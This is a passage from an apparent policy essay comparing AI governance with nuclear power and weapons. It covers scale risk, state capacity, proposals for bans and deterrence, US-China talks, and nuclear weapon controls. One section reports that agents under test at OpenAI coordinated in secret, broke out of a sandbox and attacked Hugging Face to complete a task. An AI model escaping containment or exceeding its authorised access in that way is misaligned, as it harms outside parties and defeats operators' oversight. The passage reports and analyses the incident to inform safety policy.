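100 × 0.00005 = 0.005 meltdowns a year,

or one every 200 years, which Weinberg found acceptable. For a world with 10,000 reactors it means

10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.5 meltdowns a year,

or one every two years, which he did not. Each reactor is as safe as before, and the owner of a single one has no reason to worry more. He expected engineers to keep lowering the risk, as they had with aircraft, but he thought a large system would need stronger institutions as well.

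The same multiplication applies to AI, with larger numbers. If a system does something dangerous once in a million tasks, its developer may never see the failure in testing, but a system that handles ten million tasks a day will fail this way about ten times a day. Copies of a model also share the same weights and flaws, so their failures may come in clusters. A successful demonstration is evidence that the developer can build the system, but whoever governs it must also deal with the failures that appear only at scale.

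Weinberg also worried about who would be responsible for a reactor, since its owner can never simply abandon it. In *Outline for an Acceptable Nuclear Future*, he asked what would happen if an accident bankrupted the utility that owned one. Governments have reason to ask the same about a company that holds the weights of a dangerous AI system. Weinberg wanted to confine the plants to a small number of isolated sites, with security as strict as during the war, and he accepted that this meant less freedom for the perhaps 200,000 people who would run them. Such confinement and security would be much harder to impose on a product that companies sell to the public.

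Nuclear Green, an enthusiast's blog, objects that Weinberg's laboratory had already found a way out of the bargain with its molten-salt reactor, which the blog claims would be much safer and would destroy the most dangerous long-lived waste. The blog may be too optimistic about the reactor, but a better design does leave institutions with less to do, and aligned AI would be a better design in this sense. Even so, somebody would have to make sure that every developer used it. Weinberg expected technical measures to prevent small groups from stealing nuclear material, but he thought that stopping governments from acquiring bombs would require political mechanisms that nobody had yet invented.

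### How AI differs from the atomic bomb

Politicians more often compare AI with the atomic bomb than with nuclear power. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, the nuclear comparison has won out over at least fifty others. The article cites the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Joseph Martin and Marta Halina warned in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that such comparisons take their authority from a famous success. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero take a similar view in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) but think some lessons transfer. The objections concern who builds the technology, how it spreads, whether it is a single product and whether it acts on its own.

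The US government had unusual advantages in building the atomic bomb in 1942. Martin and Halina point out that many leading European scientists had emigrated to America during the 1930s, that the war let the government put almost everyone with the relevant skills on one project, and that people worked urgently because they feared a German bomb. They also doubted that a state could spend so much in peacetime. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, when its cost reached $12 billion in 1993. AI data centres now attract far more money than the bomb cost, even in peacetime, but most of it is private. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

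Two newspaper columns of October 2026 emphasized this contrast. In one, carried by Mint, the writer calls the development of AI and of the bomb "polar opposites". The US government started and oversaw the whole atomic project and understood exactly what science and technology it was dealing with. Afterwards it controlled nuclear technology at home and tried to stop or slow its nonpeaceful use abroad. With AI, companies choose the goals, employ most of the leading specialists and know their own systems best, so officials must often ask the people they are supposed to regulate what is going on.

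The economic historian Adam Tooze wrote in a *Financial Times* column that the main figures in AI are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential danger and asked for the pace of development to be regulated, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their companies from competition. Tooze traced this to the period after the Cold War, when research spending moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies at first paid for AI from their own cash, but the race towards AGI has since tied them to Wall Street. These conflicts of interest make AI harder to govern even if every warning is sincere, because officials cannot easily tell sincere warnings from commercially motivated ones.

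But private interests also played a part in the nuclear age. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, and says the contractors who received much of it did their best to keep Washington alarmed. The claim that "the government understood" also needs some qualification, since congressional leaders knew nothing of the bomb project until 1944. The people who understood the science were a small group within or employed by the state.

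The scientists' understanding of the bomb also did not determine how the government used it. Martin and Halina describe the Franck Report, in which physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and foresaw an arms race and the difficulty of international control. The government used it against two cities. Martin and Halina see one strong similarity between the bomb and AI, which is that success requires managing the technology as well as making it work, and they doubt that the Manhattan Project managed the bomb successfully. This case is better evidence that building and governing are separate abilities than the contrast between state and company, because in 1945 a single government had the scientists, the money and the authority but still had no solution to the arms race.

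AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons do. Klyman and Piliero observe that reactors, centrifuges and fuel are large, and that intelligence agencies notice when they cross borders. A developer who publishes a model's weights can do very little to stop others from using them, and anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Commercial motives also encourage AI's spread. The US Defense Department uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". The War on the Rocks article contrasts this with AI companies, whose business depends on getting their products to as many people as possible. It does credit them with some restraint, such as Anthropic's limited initial release of its Claude Mythos 5 model.

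Chips are the main exception. Klyman and Piliero accept that advanced AI requires a scarce physical input, just as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Governments can therefore limit who trains the most capable systems more easily than they can limit the copying of a finished one. A country that controls its chips well might still be unable to stop a system from spreading if a single file leaks.

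The bomb was also a single product with one purpose, and after the test in New Mexico everybody knew that it worked. Martin and Halina argued that the Manhattan Project could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, which left mostly engineering problems: how to separate the right kind of uranium, make enough plutonium and detonate it. In AI, they wrote, nobody understands the principles that underlie intelligence, and experts do not even agree on how they would recognise AGI. Developers have since built far more capable systems without settling either matter, so the lack of theory has not been the obstacle to building that Martin and Halina expected, though it still makes it hard to predict what the systems will do.

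AI is also harder to regulate because it has many purposes. Klyman and Piliero say that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, and the United States has relied on this in agreements with nearly 50 countries. A model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and it has no separate component for the harmful use that inspectors could prohibit. The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is slightly less sharp than they suggest, because the breeder reactors that Weinberg wanted depended on reprocessing plutonium for civilian power. Still, inspectors can look for a reprocessing plant. Dangerous requests to a chatbot are harder to detect because they look much like ordinary ones.

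Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison than the bomb. The grid began in private hands and grew piecemeal, and people argued for years about who should control it. Governments had to regulate it before it could work on a large scale. If AI resembles the grid, the critics' first claim is weaker in one respect, because states learned to govern electricity without having invented it. But that took a long time, and AI, unlike a grid, might try to evade regulation.

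### A bomb has no aims

The comparison fails most completely because advanced AI can act on its own and a bomb cannot, a difference that supports the claim about alignment more than the claim about governing. If loyal guards keep a bomb and only the right people can arm it, the state has almost all the control it needs. The remaining danger is an accident, such as a faulty switch, which engineers can study and repair without the risk that the system will find a way around the repair, as an AI might.

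An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as writing code, running it and reading the result. The operator usually specifies the goal and leaves the steps to the agent. If one step fails, the agent tries another. This makes agents useful, but the operator has not approved the new step in advance and may not have imagined it. Because any instruction leaves things out, an agent can reach the stated goal in a way its operator would have forbidden. An agent has aims in the sense that it adjusts its behaviour to obstacles to reach some result, which does not require consciousness or ill will.

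A homing torpedo also adjusts its course to reach a target, so AI agents differ from older weapons partly in degree. However, the torpedo's engineers wrote its steering rule and know the few things it can do. Nobody writes out an AI agent's rules in this way, and it may learn a great many kinds of action in training.

The clearest example so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox, a software environment that should have had no connection to the internet. According to War on the Rocks, the agents faced a task that its designers thought impossible. They turned an internal OpenAI repository into an unauthorised message board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided themselves into teams and concluded that they would have to leave the sandbox. They then exploited a weakness to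 reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the information they needed to complete the task.

As in the o1-preview test, OpenAI had both custody and command of the agents until they broke out. Unlike a warhead, which cannot leave its bunker on its own, the agents weakened both kinds of control by misbehaving, because they were then acting on computers that OpenAI neither owned nor supervised.

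Sceptics can reply that this was an ordinary failure of computer security, since the agents had been set a hacking task and a properly sealed sandbox would have contained them. The War on the Rocks article partly agrees, since it blames the people at OpenAI and calls for stricter sandboxes. But a sandbox that has to withstand teams of cooperating agents is a different engineering problem from a bunker that has to withstand rust and intruders. Unlike a stronger bomb, a more capable agent is also harder to contain, because it will usually find more weaknesses in whatever contains it.

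For the same reason, the most admired nuclear safeguard would help only a little. Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a weapon, and Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants the two sides to find an equivalent for AI. Such a lock would be very valuable for stopping a thief from using a stolen system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already working for authorised users. A safeguard for behaviour would have to limit what a system does after it has accepted a legitimate order, even when the limit gets in the way of its task.

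On this view, successfully building an agent does not show that its builder can align it, whether the builder is a government or a company. Companies face the same difficulty, as OpenAI found, and a more patient state project might handle it better.

### What building can contribute

Defenders of the argument from precedent can accept that the three abilities differ and still say that they draw on the same resources. Money, skilled staff, legal authority and secrecy all help a state build a technology, and a state that has gathered them for that purpose already has part of what it needs to govern. Weinberg offers some evidence for this. He thought the isolated sites at Hanford, Oak Ridge, Idaho Falls and Savannah River had each tended to create a body of professionals with a strong sense of commitment, and he wanted to use the same method for civilian nuclear power. He had run one of those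 sites, so he knew them well but was not a neutral judge of them.

The four resources do not transfer equally well from building AI to governing it. Money probably matters least, since inspecting an AI company costs far less than building one. Skilled staff matter more, because someone who has trained a large model is more likely to notice when a developer's account of its training makes no sense. But engineers who are busy building a new system are not available to inspect existing ones, and a government in a hurry will be tempted to assign its best people to building.

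Authority over a project helps officials govern that project but does little to help them govern AI elsewhere. Officials who pay for a training run can demand to see its results without waiting for a new law, but they gain no such power over foreign laboratories or people who have downloaded a model. Secrecy has the most mixed effects of the four, because it slows the technology's spread but also hides mistakes from the legislators, courts and outside experts who might correct them.

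The case for treating alignment as a separate ability is less clear. Safety researchers need computing power, technical staff and access to the most capable models, and a programme to build advanced AI would have all three. Whether more of these resources would solve the alignment problem depends on whether researchers are short of resources or ideas.

Fair historical comparisons could show how much building a technology helps a state govern it. If building does help, people who built a technology should often have gone on to staff the bodies that inspected it, and those bodies should have found faults that outsiders missed. States that built a technology should also govern it better than equally rich states that bought it from abroad. The states compared need to be equally rich because wealth might explain success at both building and governing. If buyers govern as well as builders do, a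 state can acquire governing capacity without a crash programme to build the technology.

For alignment, the useful evidence would come from how the AI systems behave. If a project's agents break their operators' limits less often as they become more capable, including in situations their training did not cover and when they have no sign that anyone is watching, then building and aligning are advancing together. If the more capable agents break the limits more often, or only get better at avoiding detection, more of the same resources will not be enough to align them.

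## The views that the state should stay out, or should stop development

Some people oppose any state programme to build advanced AI because they think a government would build it badly and gain too much power by trying. Others oppose it because they think nobody should build the most powerful systems, and they want governments to stop anyone from doing so.

### Keeping the state out

Adam Thierer, writing in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes government control of AI in any form. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares in them or a cut of their profits. He thinks both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralised experiment.

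His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas and business models will work, and that markets reveal this by letting many people try. If the state part-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He adds that governments have a poor record of owning or centrally directing important technologies, especially communications technologies, and that this can harm free speech as well as innovation. To address worries about AI's effects, he suggests taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

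This is a good argument against committing a country to one technical approach early. A crash programme can pursue a few approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with its two fuels, but companies in a market can pursue dozens. But markets mostly reveal what customers will pay for. A company soon loses customers if its chatbot insults people, but if its system misbehaves only when nobody is watching, it may lose none until the damage is done, and the victims may not be customers. Thierer would deal with such harms through general law, so his approach still needs courts and regulators that can work out what an AI system did and who was responsible.

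Another argument against state control grants Aschenbrenner nearly all his premises. Suppose that spending on AI grows a hundredfold, that the resulting systems can do every office job, and that armies cannot compete without them. A government takeover still doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private firms developed it and still produce most of it. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories, and governments are often not even the largest customers. (The internet is a weaker example, since the US Defense Department paid for its forerunner.)

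Governments usually protect a military advantage by keeping only the last steps of production secret. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and electricity, but a rival that has both still lacks the blueprints and engineers to build one. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of the supply chain.

Whether AI resembles bombers or bombs therefore depends on how much work it takes to adapt a general model for military use. In 2024 it seemed to take a lot. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 2 per cent of the tasks in a test of real software engineering, but a product that added other software around a model solved 14 to 23 per cent. If the additions matter that much, an army could buy the model on the open market and keep its own additions secret.

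The weakness of this argument is that a rival with a stolen model can also make additions to it, perhaps cheaply. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites an analysis of such additions, including better prompts and access to tools. Most improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, often at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. In some fields there may be hardly any last step to protect. People in industry and government regard Anthropic's Mythos, a general model, as an unprecedented cyberweapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The US government has since restricted who could use Anthropic's models but has not taken over the company, so the electricity comparison has so far been right about ownership but has understated the need to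 restrict access.

### When the state becomes too capable

Bullock and his co-authors worry that AGI could push a country out of what Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor", where the powers of the state and of society balance each other and freedom can survive. A state that becomes too strong for society turns into a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, while one too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan". AGI could lead to either. Cheap surveillance would strengthen the state, but companies or other groups with AGI might also become more powerful than the state, until people stopped regarding it as legitimate.

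They expect AI to change government at three levels. AI could take over decisions that individual officials now make at their discretion, such as whether somebody has a good excuse for a late benefits form. Agencies could then reorganise themselves around AI systems instead of offices full of staff. AI could also change how citizens tell their government what they want and whether it has failed them.

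A government that could watch everybody and enforce every rule would have very high state capacity by most definitions. Mann's infrastructural power measures how far the state can reach into society, not how far it should, and Fukuyama deliberately left the government's goals out of his definition. The worry about a despotic Leviathan therefore concerns limits on the state, which capacity alone does not provide. Those limits come from courts that can overrule ministers, legislatures that can withhold money, and voters who can remove a government. Some limits deliberately reduce what officials can do, as when a warrant requirement leads police to search fewer houses.

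Still, the institutions that impose limits need capacity too. A judge who cannot find out what a surveillance system recorded, or why it flagged someone, will struggle to restrain the agency that runs it. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, privacy-enhancing technologies, human oversight inside agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. These would help only if courts and legislatures learned to use AI about as quickly as the police did.

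AI may also strengthen states more slowly than people hope or fear. In one field evaluation, a tax department had a system that correctly flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the warnings, so its follow-up was slow and inconsistent. This is mildly reassuring for people worried about despotism, but discouraging for those who expect AI to repair a weak regulator.

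The absent Leviathan is also a problem for Thierer. If the state stays out and a few companies become more powerful than the government, citizens lose the protection of the courts and elections that he wants to keep free of AI socialism. He could reply that competition would stop any one company from becoming that powerful, which is plausible as long as several companies remain closely matched.

### The case for a ban

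Thierer calls global bans on AI development "extreme", like nationalisation. But a ban requires the state to stop development rather than run it, so its supporters do not need to think governments are good at building AI.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 for an international prohibition on superintelligence. He thinks a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives instead of serving as a tool, and he cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. Miotti adds that even if somebody solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

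Under Miotti's proposal, each member country would ban superintelligence at home and check on the others. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build it. Miotti admits that Washington has little interest in such cooperation, but says that people were equally doubtful about nuclear nonproliferation and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record gives his proposal only limited support, because it concerns the use of nuclear weapons, which several more states built after 1945, and Miotti wants nobody to build superintelligence at all.

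Support for a ban crosses party lines. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both signed a call for prohibition in autumn 2025. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits.

### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute Aschenbrenner's case for racing with its own assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

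Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is dangerous for three reasons. One is that it could start a war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The racing state could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand what was happening, the project stayed secret, or the rival thought it could win. Secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale, and a rival that hopes to win is by definition close behind.

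Racing also makes the builder more likely to lose control of the system. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's, and the rapid growth in ability that would make it decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that anyone who believes such a system would be decisive must take the risk of losing control of it equally seriously.

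Finally, the people in charge of an obedient superintelligence would have unprecedented power, as the Harrises also warn. Katzke and Futerman think such power probably could not coexist with democratic checks and balances. This argument is stronger for the United States than for China, where the ruling party already faces few such checks, though a Chinese leader might still fear whoever ran the project.

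They conclude from these dangers that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemmas differ in how a government ranks the possible outcomes. In the table, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
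| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. In a trust dilemma a government should race only if it thinks the rival will. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers also measure how much a government cares about each outcome, and that it puts the chance of the rival holding back at p. Holding back is then the better choice when

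4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than one half.

Katzke and Futerman infer that states need a way to check that others are keeping an agreement, since evidence of restraint raises p, the probability that the other state holds back. But they also assume the race is for a decisive weapon, so holding back alone would be terrible. If the value of that outcome falls from 1 to −5, the same calculation requires p to be greater than seven-eighths. Assuming a decisive weapon therefore makes an agreement harder to trust, as well as making a race more dangerous, and the checks would have to be very convincing.

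The argument also depends on both governments seeing the dangers this way. A government confident that it could control its superintelligence and survive the rival's reaction might prefer to race alone, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

### Deterrence and pacing

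Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others would sabotage it, perhaps starting with cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, striking its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

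Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks among the dangers of racing. Both papers predict that rivals will interfere, but they disagree about whether the threat of interference would keep the peace. Deterrence works best when everyone can recognise the act that triggers retaliation. A training run that aims at dominance is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it may look just like a run for ordinary commercial software. The advantage of deterrence over a treaty is that the rival does not have to sign anything, although a state would still need excellent intelligence about what the rival was doing.

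Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

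Other people want the means to slow AI development without committing to a ban. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for them in July 2026, and so did Amodei in an essay that September. This position is easier to support than prohibition, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that somebody should be able to slow it. But it would need much of the same state capacity as a ban. A government cannot slow development if it does not know who is training what, and one that slows only its own companies would have to accept that foreign ones might catch up.

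### What a halt would demand of a state

Most proposals for a halt rely on controlling computing hardware, because chips are easier to govern than software, which people can copy. A factory can count its chips, an exporter can refuse to ship them, and a chip that one company is using at full capacity is unavailable to others. A new training method is harder to contain, since a researcher who knows it can move to another company. The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few firms. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and that the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best chips. A government that controls any of these companies can restrict the supply for everyone.

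The first step in halting development would be to find the large computing sites, and it is probably the easiest. Data centres that train the most capable models use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025 using free, publicly available satellite images.

Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. A satellite can show the size of a building and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from the operator, measuring devices on the machines or access to the building, as well as the expertise to spot false records. Convincing evidence might also reveal secrets. Chinese inspectors who saw enough to be sure that an American data centre was obeying the rules might also learn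 how American models work.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it does not describe the present industry well. Miotti notes that OpenAI's chief executive calls it "a superintelligence research company", and the company sells its models to the public.

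A state would also have to enforce the limits at home. Congress or a parliament would have to define the prohibited activity, and officials would need the power to enter a data centre and shut it down. They would be acting against some of the richest companies in the world, and Mann observed that capitalist democracies are feeble against such dominant groups. Enforcement is harder when computing power is rented, because the user of a chip may be in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

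Finally, the agreement would have to last for years while the technology kept changing. Bullock and his co-authors report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued for four years, there would be six halvings, and a developer could reach the same performance with

1 / 2⁶ = 1/64

of the original computing power. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a fixed size. After four years, a run just below the limit could produce what had once taken a run 64 times as large. The signatories would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under inspection. Miotti accepts this difficulty and uses it as a reason for urgency, since within a few years the necessary hardware might be too small to monitor.

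Prohibition needs a great deal of capacity to govern AI but little capacity to build it. The government would need some engineers who had trained large models and people to design monitoring equipment, but nothing like the Manhattan Project. The Netherlands has one of the strongest means of enforcing a halt, without needing a national programme to build superintelligence, because it is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips.

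Prohibition is an awkward position for people who mainly distrust the government's competence, because they have to explain how officials they consider too slow and poorly informed to run an AI project could police one. The best answer is that a ban requires less judgement from officials. An inspector enforcing a limit on the size of training runs has to find out whether a run was too large, whereas a regulator who licenses a powerful system has to decide whether it is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. But that advantage shrinks if the limit has to change every year, because officials would then have to judge which smaller runs had become dangerous.

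### The dialogue between the United States and China

Any lasting halt would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have discussed AI only intermittently. They first held high-level talks on its dangers in 2023, in Woodside, California. When delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap". Even so, in Peru in November 2024, both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

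In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's announcement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two days later, when asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

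An incident channel is a much smaller undertaking than a halt, but it still requires some governing capacity. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Without domestic reporting rules, the US government might learn of an incident from the news rather than from the company involved.

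By the second week of November, the US and China were still setting up the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that Washington also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The exchange would be useful to both countries and would not oblige either to stop anything.

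Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump said that at least minimal safeguards would be positive. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

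Bessent described the summit's most specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He said this would not affect competition between the two countries. The agreement goes further than the one in Peru, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA reported that it appeared in no written statement. The agreement covers who commands AI and leaves both countries free to develop it as fast as they can. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would rule out the treaty that Miotti wants.

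## Whether states controlled the nuclear weapons they built

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Andrea Miotti disagree about almost everything a government should do with superintelligence, but both cite the nuclear record. Aschenbrenner trusts the institutions that have kept American weapons under civilian command, and Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Both assume that states kept control of what they had built. The evidence of control is good on custody and command, poor on spread, and mixed on behaviour. Many of the controls that people now admire came 15 to 45 years after the first bomb.

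### Guards, accidents and locks

States have done best at keeping custody of finished weapons. As far as the public knows, nobody has ever stolen a complete nuclear warhead. Warheads stayed in custody even after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving thousands of them in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All three countries had returned them to Russia by the end of 1996.

Nuclear material has been harder to guard. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, carried home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the losses fell within the institute's normal allowance for waste. The police caught him by chance while arresting acquaintances of his for a different theft. He had far too little for a bomb, but the institute's accounts had not shown the loss.

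Accidents have been much more common than thefts. The US military uses the term "Broken Arrow" for an accident that involves a nuclear weapon or its parts but creates no risk of war. The Defense Department has reported 32 since 1950, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016), and Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* counts six weapons never recovered. The official list omits many incidents. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* mentions a 1970s study that found incidents involving at least 1,200 American weapons between 1950 and 1968, though many were presumably minor.

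None of the American accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, according to a teaching document from the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, a US military laboratory. Only two spread nuclear material widely. In 1966 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs broke up over Palomares, Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule, Greenland. Weapons engineers deserve much of the credit, but luck also played a part. When a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. An engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

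Guards do little to stop misuse by the people who hold a weapon. By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of warheads with NATO forces in Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Members of Congress who toured the bases late that year found American bombs already loaded on allied aircraft, with one American sentry beside them. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy wondered whether this arrangement was legal and stopped sending more weapons until plans for locks were under way.

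In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed what a lock on a nuclear weapon might achieve, from easiest to hardest. It could stop a deranged individual, or satisfy the legal requirement that the United States control its weapons. It could stop American or allied units from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle. Finally, it could make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought nobody could guarantee this until engineers developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

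The locks then available were crude. Most of the larger weapons would need a numerical code, while others would have only a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Engineers had no lock ready for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon for use near the front line. Kennedy nevertheless ordered locks for every American nuclear weapon in NATO commands in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued on 6 June. Wiesner had estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. He also pointed out that installing locks did not determine who would hold the codes. It could be a distant headquarters, the American officer beside the weapon, or someone in between.

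Weapons outside NATO commands got locks later. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed its decision on locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force set the missiles' codes to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force denies this. Until 1998, Britain had bombs in service that a crew could arm with a key like the one for a bicycle lock.

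States kept custody of their warheads from 1945 onward. They did not begin protecting the weapons against misuse by the people who held them until 1962, and some weapons went without that protection for decades more.

### Who may order use

The order of 25 July 1945 to use the atomic bomb against Japan let the US air force drop more bombs as soon as they were ready, without asking President Truman again. Truman ended this on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, and from then on commanders needed his express permission. In 1948 his National Security Council confirmed in writing that the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president.

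From the late 1950s, Eisenhower secretly gave some senior commanders written authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach the president. He had a good reason, since a Soviet strike on Washington that killed the president might otherwise have prevented any reply. But several officers then held a power that the public thought only the president had, and the government did not declassify the main documents for about 40 years.

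Bad information caused most of the known close calls. In November 1979 a test of an attack scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet strike, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced similar warnings. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

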